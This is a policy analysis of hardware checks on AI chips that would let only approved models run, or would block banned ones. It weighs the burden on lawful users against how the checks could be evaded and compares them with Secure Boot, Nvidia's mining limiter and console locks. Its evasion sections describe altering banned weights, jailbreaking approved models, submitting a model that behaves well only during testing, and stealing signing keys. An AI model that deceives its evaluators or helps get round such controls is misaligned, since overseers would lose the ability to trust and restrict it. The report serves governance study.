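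With 100 reviewers, the authority could assess 20,000 of the 71,000 Qwen derivatives submitted each year. If it assessed them in the order they arrived, someone who applied at the end of the first year would wait more than two and a half years. In one year, 222 reviewers could assess the 44,000 most popular repositories, if each repository contained a single model. So a fairly small authority could serve most home users while people who fine-tuned models waited for years.

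### When a denylist refuses lawful work

A denylist authority does not have to review harmless models, but its mistakes would block some of them without warning. Even a very low error rate in fingerprinting could cause thousands of false refusals a day. If a registry update on Monday added a fingerprint that happened to match the firm's assistant, an assistant that worked on Friday would no longer load. To appeal, the firm would have to send its weights to the authority, as it would under an allowlist, and manage without the assistant in the meantime.

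Even if the error message identified the registry entry, the firm might not learn why the chip refused the model, because a similarity score does not show whether the model descends from the banned one or merely resembles it. Hosted services can make refusals less disruptive. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a safety classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. A governed chip would refuse the whole model, including its harmless uses, and would have no substitute.

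A correct refusal can also stop lawful work. Hugging Face's security team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines after hosted models blocked its investigation of the July 2026 break-in. The team analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Running the model locally also kept the credentials mentioned in the log inside the company.

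CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was dated 8 July, only days earlier. If the authority had banned the model that day, governed chips would have blocked it just before the investigators needed it. A strict allowlist would also have blocked it unless the authority had approved GLM-5.2 within about a month of its release. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, though it says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

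### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 showed how users can lose a model when access depends on central permission. Anthropic received the government's order in a letter on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. The order applied even to the company's own foreign employees, and American customers lost access too because Anthropic could not screen users by nationality. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

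Customers had little chance to prepare or object. The US government never published the order in the Federal Register, its official journal, and a second letter on 26 June exempted only "certain trusted partners", The National Law Review reports. Haitham Mengad, who runs a music start-up, told Dawn that losing Fable 5 made him realise "it's almost like a drug". The model returned 19 days after the order, with a new safety classifier that blocked harmless coding requests more often.

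Anthropic maintains that less capable models could find the same software flaws that had alarmed the government, though it has a commercial interest in making that claim. It still wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

Fable 5 was a hosted service, so Anthropic could switch it off on its own servers. Nobody could have done that to a downloaded model, but governed chips would make it possible. A denylist authority could disable downloaded copies through the next registry update, and an allowlist authority could let their licences expire. A chip would be no better than Anthropic at checking a user's nationality, so an order against some users could again cut off everyone.

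If the authority stopped working, perhaps because of a budget dispute or a cyberattack, denylist chips would keep running the same models, at least until the registry expired. Allowlist users would get no new approvals, and each of their existing models would stop when its licence ran out.

### Exemptions that leave the list alone

The authority could grant research licences that let named chips at a university or laboratory skip the check. The safety researcher would apply once instead of submitting 20 models a week, and she would not have to reveal her results. But the list would no longer restrict anyone who could use those chips, including a dishonest employee or an intruder.

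Research licences are riskier under a denylist. A licensed laboratory might alter a banned model so heavily that its fingerprint no longer matched the one on the list. If the altered copy leaked, ordinary governed chips would run it, whereas chips with an allowlist would still block it. Under either list, an established university would probably qualify for a licence more easily than an independent researcher. The government's early exemption of "trusted partners" from the Fable order suggests that licensing decisions might favour institutions it already trusts.

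A developer mode would let any owner turn off the check, so without further conditions the check would stop only people who did not bother to use the mode. The manufacturer could limit the mode to one chip at a time, which would suit the university group and most work on small models but would prevent the largest models from running at full speed. According to 华尔街见闻, the largest open model that Chinese laboratories released in each of the first seven months of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 377 to 1,390 gigabytes, far more than fits in the memory of one H200. Someone could still run such a model slowly by feeding the weights to the chip in pieces, and a banned model that fitted on one chip would run at full speed.

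Owners could also enrol their own keys, so that a chip accepted models signed by either the owner or the authority. The software firm could then sign each Monday's assistant in seconds and reveal nothing. It would gain some security, because an intruder without the firm's key could not load an unapproved model on its chips. But the check would no longer restrict the owner, so a criminal group could sign its own models just as easily. The authority could make owners register their keys under their real names, which might deter some criminals and help investigators after an attack.

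A narrower version would work well with a denylist. The owner's key could override a fingerprint match but not an exact hash match. The firm could then fix a mistake immediately, and the chip would still refuse unaltered copies of banned models. But the authority would have no protection against an altered copy if an owner was willing to sign it.

### The dispute over open models in 2026

The public argument in 2026 was about legal bans and tests before release, and neither side seems to have discussed lists on chips. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, argues that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. It adds that customers can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, and that outside researchers can find weaknesses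 that a closed company might miss. It concedes that modified versions of released models are "difficult to trace or reverse".

Some uses have no obvious commercial supplier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and a model that lets East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava on a phone without a signal. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that researchers in Lausanne built a medical model with the Red Cross. Mozilla emphasises that the builders in its examples did not have to ask permission, which a strict allowlist would have required.

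Many of the letter's supporters also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open models, and Hugging Face hosts them. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in 2026, more than any other organisation, and optimised many of them for their own chips. Axios notes that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones, which critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, call potential regulatory capture. But commercial interest does not explain every position. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though both depend on closed models, which left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline.

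Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post that the company had never sought a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", but doubted that openness generally helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and he welcomed industry proposals that would exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities.

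Amodei also objected that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not affect criminals. A check on the chip would partly answer this objection, because it would also apply to criminals who had governed chips. A denylist of models that failed his proposed tests would not restrict most of the work the letter praises. An allowlist would fit his position only if it exempted weaker models, because otherwise the cassava model would need a licence.

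Restriction might also harm people beyond those whom the chip refuses. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without supervised alternatives drives people to less visible tools and makes poorer countries more dependent on foreign cloud providers. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey concerned workplace rules, so it is only indirect evidence about chips. Gomes favours hardware safeguards, provided people can still obtain and adapt open models. A short denylist would largely meet that condition, while an allowlist would meet it only if approvals were quick and affordable enough for people in poorer countries.

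## How easily could each design be evaded?

Lawful users would bear these burdens whether or not the check stopped anyone dangerous. Someone can easily evade a denylist by altering a banned model's weights, but this fails against an allowlist because the altered file has no licence. To run a banned model on an allowlist chip, an evader has to deceive the authority, steal from it, or disguise the model as other work. Both designs fail if someone breaks the chip's security or uses a chip without the check. The evidence consists of security assessments of related designs, and the rest is inference.

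### Changing a banned model until it runs

Evading a registry of exact hashes takes almost no skill. Some people would do it accidentally by downloading a quantised copy that the authority had not yet listed. If the authority updates the registry weekly and somebody publishes a new copy every week, one version will nearly always run. Removing the copies from Hugging Face would not solve the problem. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that people who have downloaded weights can share them by other means. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server.

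Fingerprints make evasion harder because the best ones survive quantisation and ordinary fine-tuning. An evader has to change the model more drastically, which may damage its useful abilities. Published tests of fingerprints mostly used ordinary derivatives, so they give little idea of how much ability a model would lose in a determined attempt at evasion.

The evader can also use a governed chip to test whether an altered copy of a banned model still matches the denylist. Petrie and Aarne foresee a similar problem with random checks on network traffic, where an attacker could use a spare device to learn which changes go unnoticed. They suggest that the system respond to a mismatch by slowing down somewhat unpredictably, so that the attacker can't get a clear result from the spare device. A denylist chip could respond to a match in the same way, but a firm whose model falsely matched a banned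 one would then have an erratic chip and no error message to explain it.

### Getting a harmful model past an allowlist

The simplest way to evade an allowlist is to misuse an approved model, since a licence covers the model's weights but doesn't restrict what people ask it. NTIA notes that users of closed models can find instructions for jailbreaks online, and they would also circulate for approved open models. The attacker would still get only the approved model's abilities. The authority could revoke the licence, but lawful users would then lose the model too.

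A developer could instead get a harmful model approved by submitting one that behaves well only during testing. The licence might also fail to identify the model properly. Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a badly specified hashing scheme could give two very different models the same hash, even if nobody had broken the hash function. For example, the scheme might not fix the order of the numbers. The authority could correct this, but it would have to reissue every licence.

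Disguising a model as another kind of computation would take considerable programming skill, and the disguised model would probably run more slowly. However, once one person had written the software, others could download and run it, unless governed chips accepted only signed programs. A disguise might also defeat a denylist fingerprint that depends on identifying a model's layers, but altering the weights would usually be an easier way to evade it.

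Stealing the authority's private key is much harder and would do more damage. The thief could license any model for any chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. Suppose each of three regulators has a 1% chance of losing its key in a given year, and the losses are independent. The chance that at least two lose their keys is

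3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single regulator. The real risk would be higher if the regulators stored their keys on the same equipment, since one flaw could expose them all.

A stolen key would also defeat a denylist, because the thief could sign an empty registry with a higher version number than the real one.

### Defeating the chip or avoiding it

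A flaw in the firmware could let an owner skip the check under either design. So could a leak of the manufacturer's firmware-signing key, because anyone who obtained it could sign a version without the check. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* adds that an attacker might persuade an employee of the manufacturer to insert a backdoor. Requiring several regulators to sign licences would not prevent this, since the altered firmware could ignore licences.

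A physical attack interferes with the hardware. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common kind disturbs the chip's voltage during start-up, so that an unprotected chip accepts firmware without a valid signature. Manufacturers have defences against this, such as repeating important steps and comparing the results. More ambitious attackers use laboratory equipment to read or edit the circuits.

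Using a chip without the check is usually easier than defeating the check. Rohlf (2024) argues that hardware controls on AI offer no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has them, because an adversary will get the computation it needs in the easiest way available. This is a fair description of anyone with a modest budget, as long as older GPUs remain available, but it overstates the case for a home user who owns one governed GPU and won't buy another.

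### Evasions that spread and evasions that must be repeated

An altered weights file takes work to make once, and then everyone can download it. A physical attack takes work on every chip. If *F* is the cost of developing an evasion and *c* is the cost of applying it to one more chip, then the total cost for *n* chips is

*C*(*n*) = *F* + *cn*.

For an evasion that spreads, *c* is close to zero. Suppose a firmware flaw costs $2 million to find, and a physical attack costs $2 million to develop plus $5,000 per chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $2 million with the flaw and $52 million with the physical attack. If both methods were published, a second group could use the flaw for almost nothing but would still pay $5,000 per chip for the physical attack.

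Rohlf likewise distinguishes attacking a flaw common to all chips, which is very cheap, from extracting a different secret key from each chip with custom hardware, which could cost much more. He argues that a secure design must make the cost of an attack grow at least in proportion to the number of chips.

| Evasion | Design it defeats | Skill needed to develop it | What each later user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
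| Altering the weights | Denylist | Low against hashes, higher against fingerprints | A download |
| Misusing an approved model | Allowlist | Low to moderate | A copy of the prompts |
| Winning approval for a harmful model | Allowlist | High | A download, until revocation takes effect |
| Presenting a model as other computation | Mainly allowlist | High | A download |
| Stealing the authority's key | Both | Very high | A forged licence or registry |
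| Exploiting a firmware flaw | Both | High | A download and a vulnerable chip |
| Attacking the chip physically | Both | High | Equipment and work on every chip |
| Using a chip without the check | Both | None | Another chip |

The same firmware flaw can be exploited on many chips, but only while they run the flawed version. A block on reinstalling older firmware does not help if an owner never installs the corrected version. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* explains that the flaw then remains usable indefinitely. If 5% of a million governed chips never received the correction, 50,000 would stay vulnerable. Many of those would probably belong to evaders, who have the most reason to refuse the update. A compulsory update would help only if the flaw did not also let owners avoid it.

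Leaked keys spread in a similar way. An update could replace the authority's public key, and software could re-sign the genuine licences, but chips without the update would still accept forged ones. A leak of the manufacturer's key would be worse, because updates depend on it. Nvidia's H100 documentation lists "key revocation" among the chip's firmware protections, so Nvidia might be able to retire a leaked key on chips it could still update.

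A physical attack normally has to be repeated on each chip, but if many chips hold the same secret, extracting it from one exposes the rest. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure that disables a chip by destroying the key to its encrypted firmware. An attacker who obtained a single unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a rogue employee, could use it to revive every disabled chip.

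Someone with a few unlocked chips could also run a banned model as an online service, whose customers would need no special chip or skill. However, a server can handle only a limited number of requests, and investigators may be able to find it and shut it down.

### What security assessments have found

Most of the assessments analyse designs on paper and do not report attacks on working chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* argues that physical attacks on its firmware-only design might require expensive equipment and be difficult to apply reliably to thousands of chips. That would make them a poor way to assemble the hardware for a large training run. But four H200s can hold a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight, so a group that only wanted to run a downloaded model could work slowly and tolerate ruining a few chips.

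An enclosure would make each attack harder. O'Gara and colleagues call an enclosure tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has attacked it. A tamper-respondent device reacts to the attack, for example by deleting its keys. Tamper-evident enclosures deter only people who expect an inspection and fear being caught, while tamper-respondent devices can also stop an owner who breaks the rules openly.

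Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. They still conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That cost determines how many chips a state could unlock. AI chips are harder to enclose than small security devices. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so an enclosure has to conduct heat well or let air or liquid through without giving an attacker a way in.

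O'Gara and colleagues report that engineers have not extensively tested existing protections on high-performance AI chips. The microscopes and ion beams that attackers use to examine and alter circuits are getting cheaper, but newer chips have smaller features and more layers, which can make a security circuit harder to find. It is therefore unclear whether attacks will become easier overall.

Physical work that must be repeated on every card can also be done on an industrial scale. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. These reports suggest that buyers will pay to have individual cards modified when AI hardware is valuable enough, although the conversions did not involve defeating a check like the one proposed here.

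The workshop's report suggests varying chip designs, so that a successful attack on one design would unlock only some chips. It also says that replacing chips every few years should limit the damage, provided manufacturers fix known flaws in each new generation. Replacement offers less protection for allowlists and denylists, since old chips can still run published models.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger defence against physical attack. Thousands of small "security blocks" spread through the chip would each stop an essential operation unless the chip had a recent licence. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

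The design is meant to stop a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. That works out to about $100,000 per chip, so a group that needed only four chips could spend as much per chip with $400,000.

The manufacturer would build the authority's public key permanently into each block. If the matching private key leaked, the authority could not replace the public key on existing chips. Petrie therefore suggests using different keys for different batches and requiring several parties to approve each use of a private key.

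The blocks control whether a chip may operate but not which model it runs. To enforce a model list, the part of the chip that hashed the weights would have to signal the blocks to continue or stop. An attacker could target that part instead of the thousands of blocks, unless engineers protected it equally well.

For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts about how states could verify AI agreements. They expect that it will be possible to circumvent checks on the chip until research and engineering advance substantially, and they warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. Later work supports this view. Gloria Z reports that researchers have documented numerous attacks on protected execution, including some that break the privacy of AI services that rely on it.

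These findings give little reason to trust a firmware check on today's chips to stop a skilled attacker with physical access. There is more reason to trust checks on future hardware, but that depends on protections that engineers have not yet tested at the scale and temperature of AI chips.

### A casual user, a criminal group and a state

O'Gara and colleagues, following an earlier classification, distinguish adversaries by how much they will spend and whether they mind being caught. A casual user spends little and might follow a link to a modified model, but won't develop an attack or buy a second GPU. A denylist would stop this user from running a listed model unless someone else had published a modified copy that runs. Such copies would be easy to find if the denylist used exact hashes, but a good fingerprint might make them scarce for a time. An allowlist would deter this user better,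 because an altered copy would not run without a working exploit for the user's own chip, though the user could still misuse an approved model.

A criminal group has money and wants to stay hidden. If it needs only a few chips, it can buy older, unchecked GPUs, and neither design will stop it from running a banned model. An allowlist would restrict larger operations, because a group that wanted to run a banned model on 1,000 chips could not rent governed chips from a cloud provider to do so. It would have to collect 1,000 unchecked chips or get around the firmware. Under a denylist, it could rent governed chips and load an altered copy of the model.

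A state has far more ways to evade either design. Petrie and Aarne expect that a covert operation could involve hundreds of specialists, while a state that openly broke an agreement might assign thousands of experts to find flaws. A state that helped design or manufacture the chips could introduce weaknesses in advance. One with its own chip industry could also make chips without the check. Rohlf noted in 2024 that China had signalled plans to start at least 18 semiconductor projects that year.

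Neither design would stop a capable state from breaching openly. A state that wanted to keep its breach secret would face more risk, because each additional chip and employee makes discovery more likely. Baker and colleagues propose supplementing technical checks with whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. But large groups can keep secrets. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in the deception.

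An allowlist would make inspections simpler, because an inspector who found an unlicensed model running would already have evidence of a violation. Under a denylist, the inspector would still have to show that the model was banned or derived from a banned one. Baker and colleagues considered only operations that use thousands of chips for months, so their methods would probably miss a small group with a few GPUs.

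### Is an imperfect barrier worth having?

Petrie and Aarne argue that a protection can be useful without being unbreakable if most people would lose more than they gain by evading it. They give the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations harder. This example is weak because the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a member.

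Removable safeguards on open models are a closer comparison. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers safeguards released alongside a model useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, even though users can trivially disable them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* similarly argues that a safeguard should not be left out just because it can be removed.

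Some serious misuse needs very little hardware. *We have no plan for preventing loss of control*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that giving clear instructions for a dangerous weapon and some help with laboratory errors would take very little computation. Making it expensive to unlock thousands of chips would do little to stop someone who needs only one.

Which argument is stronger depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a barrier stops 95% of attempts. If the harm comes from many small frauds of similar size, the barrier prevents about 95% of it. If one success would be catastrophic, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. For *N* independent attempts, that chance is 1 − 0.95^*N*, which is 23% for five attempts and over 99% for 100.

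Once someone publishes an altered copy of a banned model that a denylist fails to recognize, the denylist can fail for everyone who wants that model, including the casual users it was most likely to deter. The argument that an imperfect barrier is still a useful deterrent is therefore stronger for an allowlist. A published firmware exploit could also spread widely, but finding one takes more skill than altering a file, and an update can block it on the chips that receive the update.

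## What happened when other devices used such lists?

Manufacturers have built comparable checks into PCs, graphics cards, phones, games consoles and disc players. None of these checks concerns AI models, but in each case a company tried to control what its devices would run after it had sold them. The PC is the most useful example because its firmware holds both an allowlist and a denylist.

### An allowlist and a denylist in every PC

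Secure Boot is a feature of UEFI, the standard firmware that starts a modern PC. Before Windows or Linux can load, the firmware has to run a small boot program, which Secure Boot makes it check first. According to *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, by the security company ESET, the firmware runs a program only if an allowlist called db covers it and a denylist called dbx does not. Both lists contain hashes and certificates (a certificate ties a public key to its owner and has an expiry date).

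Most manufacturers put Microsoft's certificates into db at the factory. A developer can therefore submit boot software to Microsoft, and once Microsoft has signed it, the software will start on the vast majority of PCs. Microsoft also issues the updates to dbx. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, anyone who holds one of the higher-level keys, possibly including the PC's manufacturer, can change both lists.

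Secure Boot's denylist, dbx, can be much shorter than a registry of banned models, which would have to name every dangerous model. The firmware already refuses unsigned programs, so dbx only has to name programs whose approval was later withdrawn. UEFI Forum's *Access to the UEFI Revocation List Files* describes its contents as the signatures of previously approved software. Secure Boot is in effect an allowlist with a list of withdrawn approvals, and most of its problems have come from withdrawing approvals.

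Secure Boot is meant to stop bootkits, which are malicious programs that run before the operating system and its defences. In March 2023 a news report reposted on SoylentNews said there had been no sign of real attackers getting past Secure Boot in its first 12 years. A few attacks may have gone unnoticed, since the same report notes that this layer of a computer is difficult to inspect.

Each Linux distribution builds its own boot programs and updates them often, so Microsoft signs one small program, called a shim, for each distribution. The shim contains the distribution's certificate and accepts whatever the distribution signs. ESET found that a single shim might accept from fewer than ten programs to almost a hundred. An authority for AI models could save work in the same way by approving publishers and letting them sign their own models, but it would then be responsible for files it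 had never seen.

### One flaw and 150 hashes

In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB 2, the program that most Linux distributions use to start. Every vulnerable copy had a valid signature, so Secure Boot let it run. Revoking Microsoft's signing certificates would have been the quickest remedy, but each one generally covered a year of boot software from many companies, nearly all of it harmless. Instead, the update to dbx listed 150 hashes and three vend
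ors' certificates.

According to Debian's *SBAT.md*, the specification of a later scheme, PCs typically have 32 kilobytes for revocations, and this one event used ten of them. Together with earlier entries, it brought dbx to nearly 15 kilobytes, which left room for one more event of that size but not two. Brown, in *[efi] Include Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT) metadata*, a note to the code of another boot program, says dbx could only ever hold a single-digit number of revocation events.

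The same 32 kilobytes would hold about 1,000 bare hashes. In early 2026, people published that many derivatives of Qwen every five or six days. A model registry stored on the host computer's disk would avoid the size limit, but revocations would still take a lot of work to coordinate. According to the specification, coordinating the BootHole revocation took each organisation involved many person-months, and the last devices were expected to take years.

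### Revoking by version number

The scheme that followed is called Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). Each boot program carries a short label, covered by its signature, with the name of each component and a generation number. The computer stores the lowest acceptable number for each component. If *g* is the number on the label and *g*_min the stored minimum, the program runs only if

*g* ≥ *g*_min.

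Suppose GRUB is at generation 3 when someone finds a serious flaw. The developers fix it and label the repaired version generation 4. Once everyone has had time to update, the stored minimum generation rises from 3 to 4, and every older copy stops working, whoever built it. Raising the minimum blocks copies that would otherwise take 150 hashes to list, and it takes up no extra space.

A second number is for mistakes by a single vendor. If one vendor gets the repair wrong, it issues a corrected version with its own product number raised from 1 to 2, and the minimum for that product rises too. Other vendors don't need to release anything. When GRUB moves to generation 5, the vendor's entry can be removed from the stored list, because the general minimum now excludes the faulty version. In April 2024 Microsoft released a similar version number for the program that starts Windows.

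The shim enforces SBAT, but the firmware does not. Shims older than version 15.3 do not check generation numbers, so an attacker who can install one can also run software that SBAT has revoked. Revocation by version can also disrupt legitimate users. Burmashev (2024), an Oracle engineer, mentions in the talk *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions* that vendors' updates in 2024 caused failures on computers set up to start either Windows or Linux.

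An allowlist of models could use the same idea, though nobody appears to have proposed it. Each licence could record which generation of safety tests the model had passed. If researchers discovered that the third generation of tests had missed a dangerous ability, the authority could raise the minimum generation to four, and every licence based on older tests would lapse. Harmless models would also lose their licences until someone retested them.

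A denylist could not use version numbers, because they work only when the number is part of data that an approved party has signed. A banned model either has no signed version number or has one that anybody could remove.

### Repaired software that still let attackers in

The 12-year run ended with BlackLotus, a bootkit that criminals were selling in October 2022 for $5,000 a licence. It relied on Baton Drop, a flaw in the program that starts Windows. Microsoft had repaired the flaw in January 2022, but Maruccia's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit can defeat Secure Boot protection* reported that the old versions still had valid signatures and nobody had added them to dbx. An attacker could put an old version on a fully updated computer, and the firmware would accept it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* contrasts this with BootHole, after which the flawed programs were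 added to dbx.

Microsoft had reason to hesitate, because revoking the old certificate on a PC that still depends on it leaves the PC unable to start. It therefore set out four steps: install a new certificate in db, replace the program that starts Windows, put the old certificate into dbx, and raise the minimum version number. It warned that testing might reveal problems in a device's firmware that only the manufacturer could fix. The process began in May 2023. Microsoft provided the means to revoke the old certificate in 2024, but owners had to start the revocation themselves.

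Few people took the manual step to revoke the flawed versions. In October 2026 Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) described a successor to BlackLotus that exploited the same flaw. Infobae's *Un software espía infectó equipos con Windows que tenían todas las actualizaciones* (2026) reports that the attackers targeted diplomatic organisations in Central Asia and that every victim had a fully updated version of Windows. Kaspersky complained that the instructions for the manual step were hard to find on Microsoft's website. Microsoft has given no date for making the revocation automatic, so more than four and a half years after the repair, the flawed versions still run on most PCs whose owners have only installed the ordinary updates.

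Sometimes the authority does not know what it has approved. ESET found 11 old shims that Microsoft had signed and apparently forgotten. One belonged to the software that Finland's examination board uses for school-leaving exams. A shim works on any PC that accepts Microsoft's certificate for outside developers, so an attacker could use the Finnish one on computers that had never run the exam software. ESET reported the problem on 16 February 2026, and the revocations went out on 9 June, 113 days later. Public records of approved shims go back only to 2017, and ESET says nobody can reliably tell how many older ones remain.

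An authority that signed models would need a public record of every licence from the first day. Approving two million existing models in bulk would make an allowlist bearable for users, but the authority might later have to withdraw any of those signatures.

### What happened when the certificates expired

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates date from 2011 and expired in three stages during 2026. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026), the key that authorises changes to the lists expired on 24 June, the certificate for other companies' boot software on 27 June, and the one for Windows on 19 October.

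No computer stopped working because of the expiry. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that a PC without the replacement certificates still starts normally and installs ordinary updates, but can no longer receive new revocations or repairs to its boot software. The firmware does not check the expiry date, so anything signed under the old certificates still runs unless dbx forbids it. Microsoft could therefore keep signing with one of them until the day it expired.

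Expiry therefore left old approvals in force, while PCs that missed the change could no longer receive new bans. Microsoft described the replacement as one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in Windows history, in a statement quoted by Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026). It still missed many machines. Windows 10 computers get the new certificates only if their owners have enrolled in an extended support programme, and TechRadar's *Microsoft's Secure Boot replacements could be bad news for Windows 10 users* put Windows 10 at 36% of Windows PCs in January 2026.

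The designers of a governed chip would face the same choice. If the chip enforces expiry dates, a botched renewal could suddenly disable a hospital's or a bank's models. If the chip ignores expiry dates, a licence granted by mistake remains valid for the life of the chip.

Of these cases, Secure Boot is technically the most similar to a check on models, and it also uses signed updates and protected lists. But a PC's owner normally wants Secure Boot to work, and the attacker is an intruder. Even so, most owners did not take the extra step that would have protected them. The owner of a governed chip who wanted to run a banned model would have good reason to skip that step, so a model authority could not rely on voluntary revocation. There are also far fewer boot programs than models, and hardly anyone makes a new one every week.

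### Nvidia's limit on mining

On 18 February 2021, a week before its RTX 3060 graphics card for gamers went on sale, Nvidia announced that the card would recognise Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Cryptocurrency miners were buying Nvidia's cards in bulk because they could earn money by using them to compute hashes for the Ethereum network. Nvidia said that the driver, the firmware and the chip all took part in the check, so nobody could remove it just by editing the driver.

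This was in effect a denylist with one entry, which the card detected by behaviour rather than by hash. Other uses, including games and AI, ran at full speed.

| Date | What changed | Approximate Ethereum rate of an RTX 3060 (million hashes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | The card goes on sale with the limit | 25 |
| March 2021 | Nvidia publishes a test driver that lacks the limit | Up to 50 |
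| August 2021 | Mining software recovers about 70% of full speed on newer limited cards | 35 |
| May 2022 | Mining software recovers full speed | 50 |

The limit first failed less than three weeks after the launch, when Nvidia released a driver for developers that left it out by mistake. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already saved copies. In May 2021 it introduced a revised limit, which the old driver could not remove, and extended it to new RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards. Miners got round part of the revised limit after about three months and all of it after about a year. In both cases the workaround was a download that worked on any affected card, so nobody had to develop a new one for each card.

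In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, stole internal files and demanded that the company remove the limit. The files it leaked included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign drivers. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used them to sign malware.

The limit only had to last until Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, about 19 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale. The limited cards' full speed was available for only the last four of those months. A partial barrier can be worth having if what it guards against will end, but people can keep using published model weights indefinitely.

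This case is uncomfortably close to that of AI chips. It involved the same manufacturer, a check split between driver and firmware, and owners who wanted to defeat it for money. Ethereum mining was also much easier to recognise than a banned model, because all miners had to run the same algorithm or the network would reject their results. Someone with a banned model can alter the weights and still get useful answers. But the limit only slowed mining, and Nvidia was protecting its supply to gamers, not public safety. A company under a legal duty might have spent more on the defence.

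### Phones and consoles that run only signed software

A phone or games console with a strict allowlist runs only programs signed by the manufacturer or someone it has authorised. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the iPhone as evidence that hardware can keep unauthorised applications off a device, and calls Apple's security module highly reliable. It also warns that such commercial protections are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the device.

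The owner is the likely attacker here, as with an AI chip, and the results have varied a great deal.

| Device | Launch | What owners could run without the maker's review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | June 2007 | From 2015, their own apps for seven days at a time with a free account | Owners removed the restriction within weeks of launch and many times afterwards; rare on recent models |
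| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | Linux, until April 2010 | Researchers recovered a signing key after about four years |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Their own software in a separate developer mode, from 2016 | No public way to run pirated games for more than ten years |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | Nothing | Unrepairable flaw published after 13 months |

In April 2018 researchers published a flaw in the Nintendo Switch's root of trust, the permanent start-up code in its Nvidia processor. No update could change that code, so the about 15 million consoles already sold would always be able to run unsigned software. Nintendo could only correct the chips in new consoles. In 2019 a researcher published a similar flaw in the start-up code of every iPhone from the 4S to the iPhone X. To exploit it, owners had to connect their phone to a computer and repeat the procedure after each restart, which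 deterred most people.

Sony made a mistake in how it produced signatures for the PlayStation 3. In December 2010 researchers showed that a private key could be calculated from the signatures Sony had published, and within weeks anyone could sign software that the consoles accepted. Sony issued updates, but it could not make consoles already sold reject the key entirely, because genuine games depended on it.

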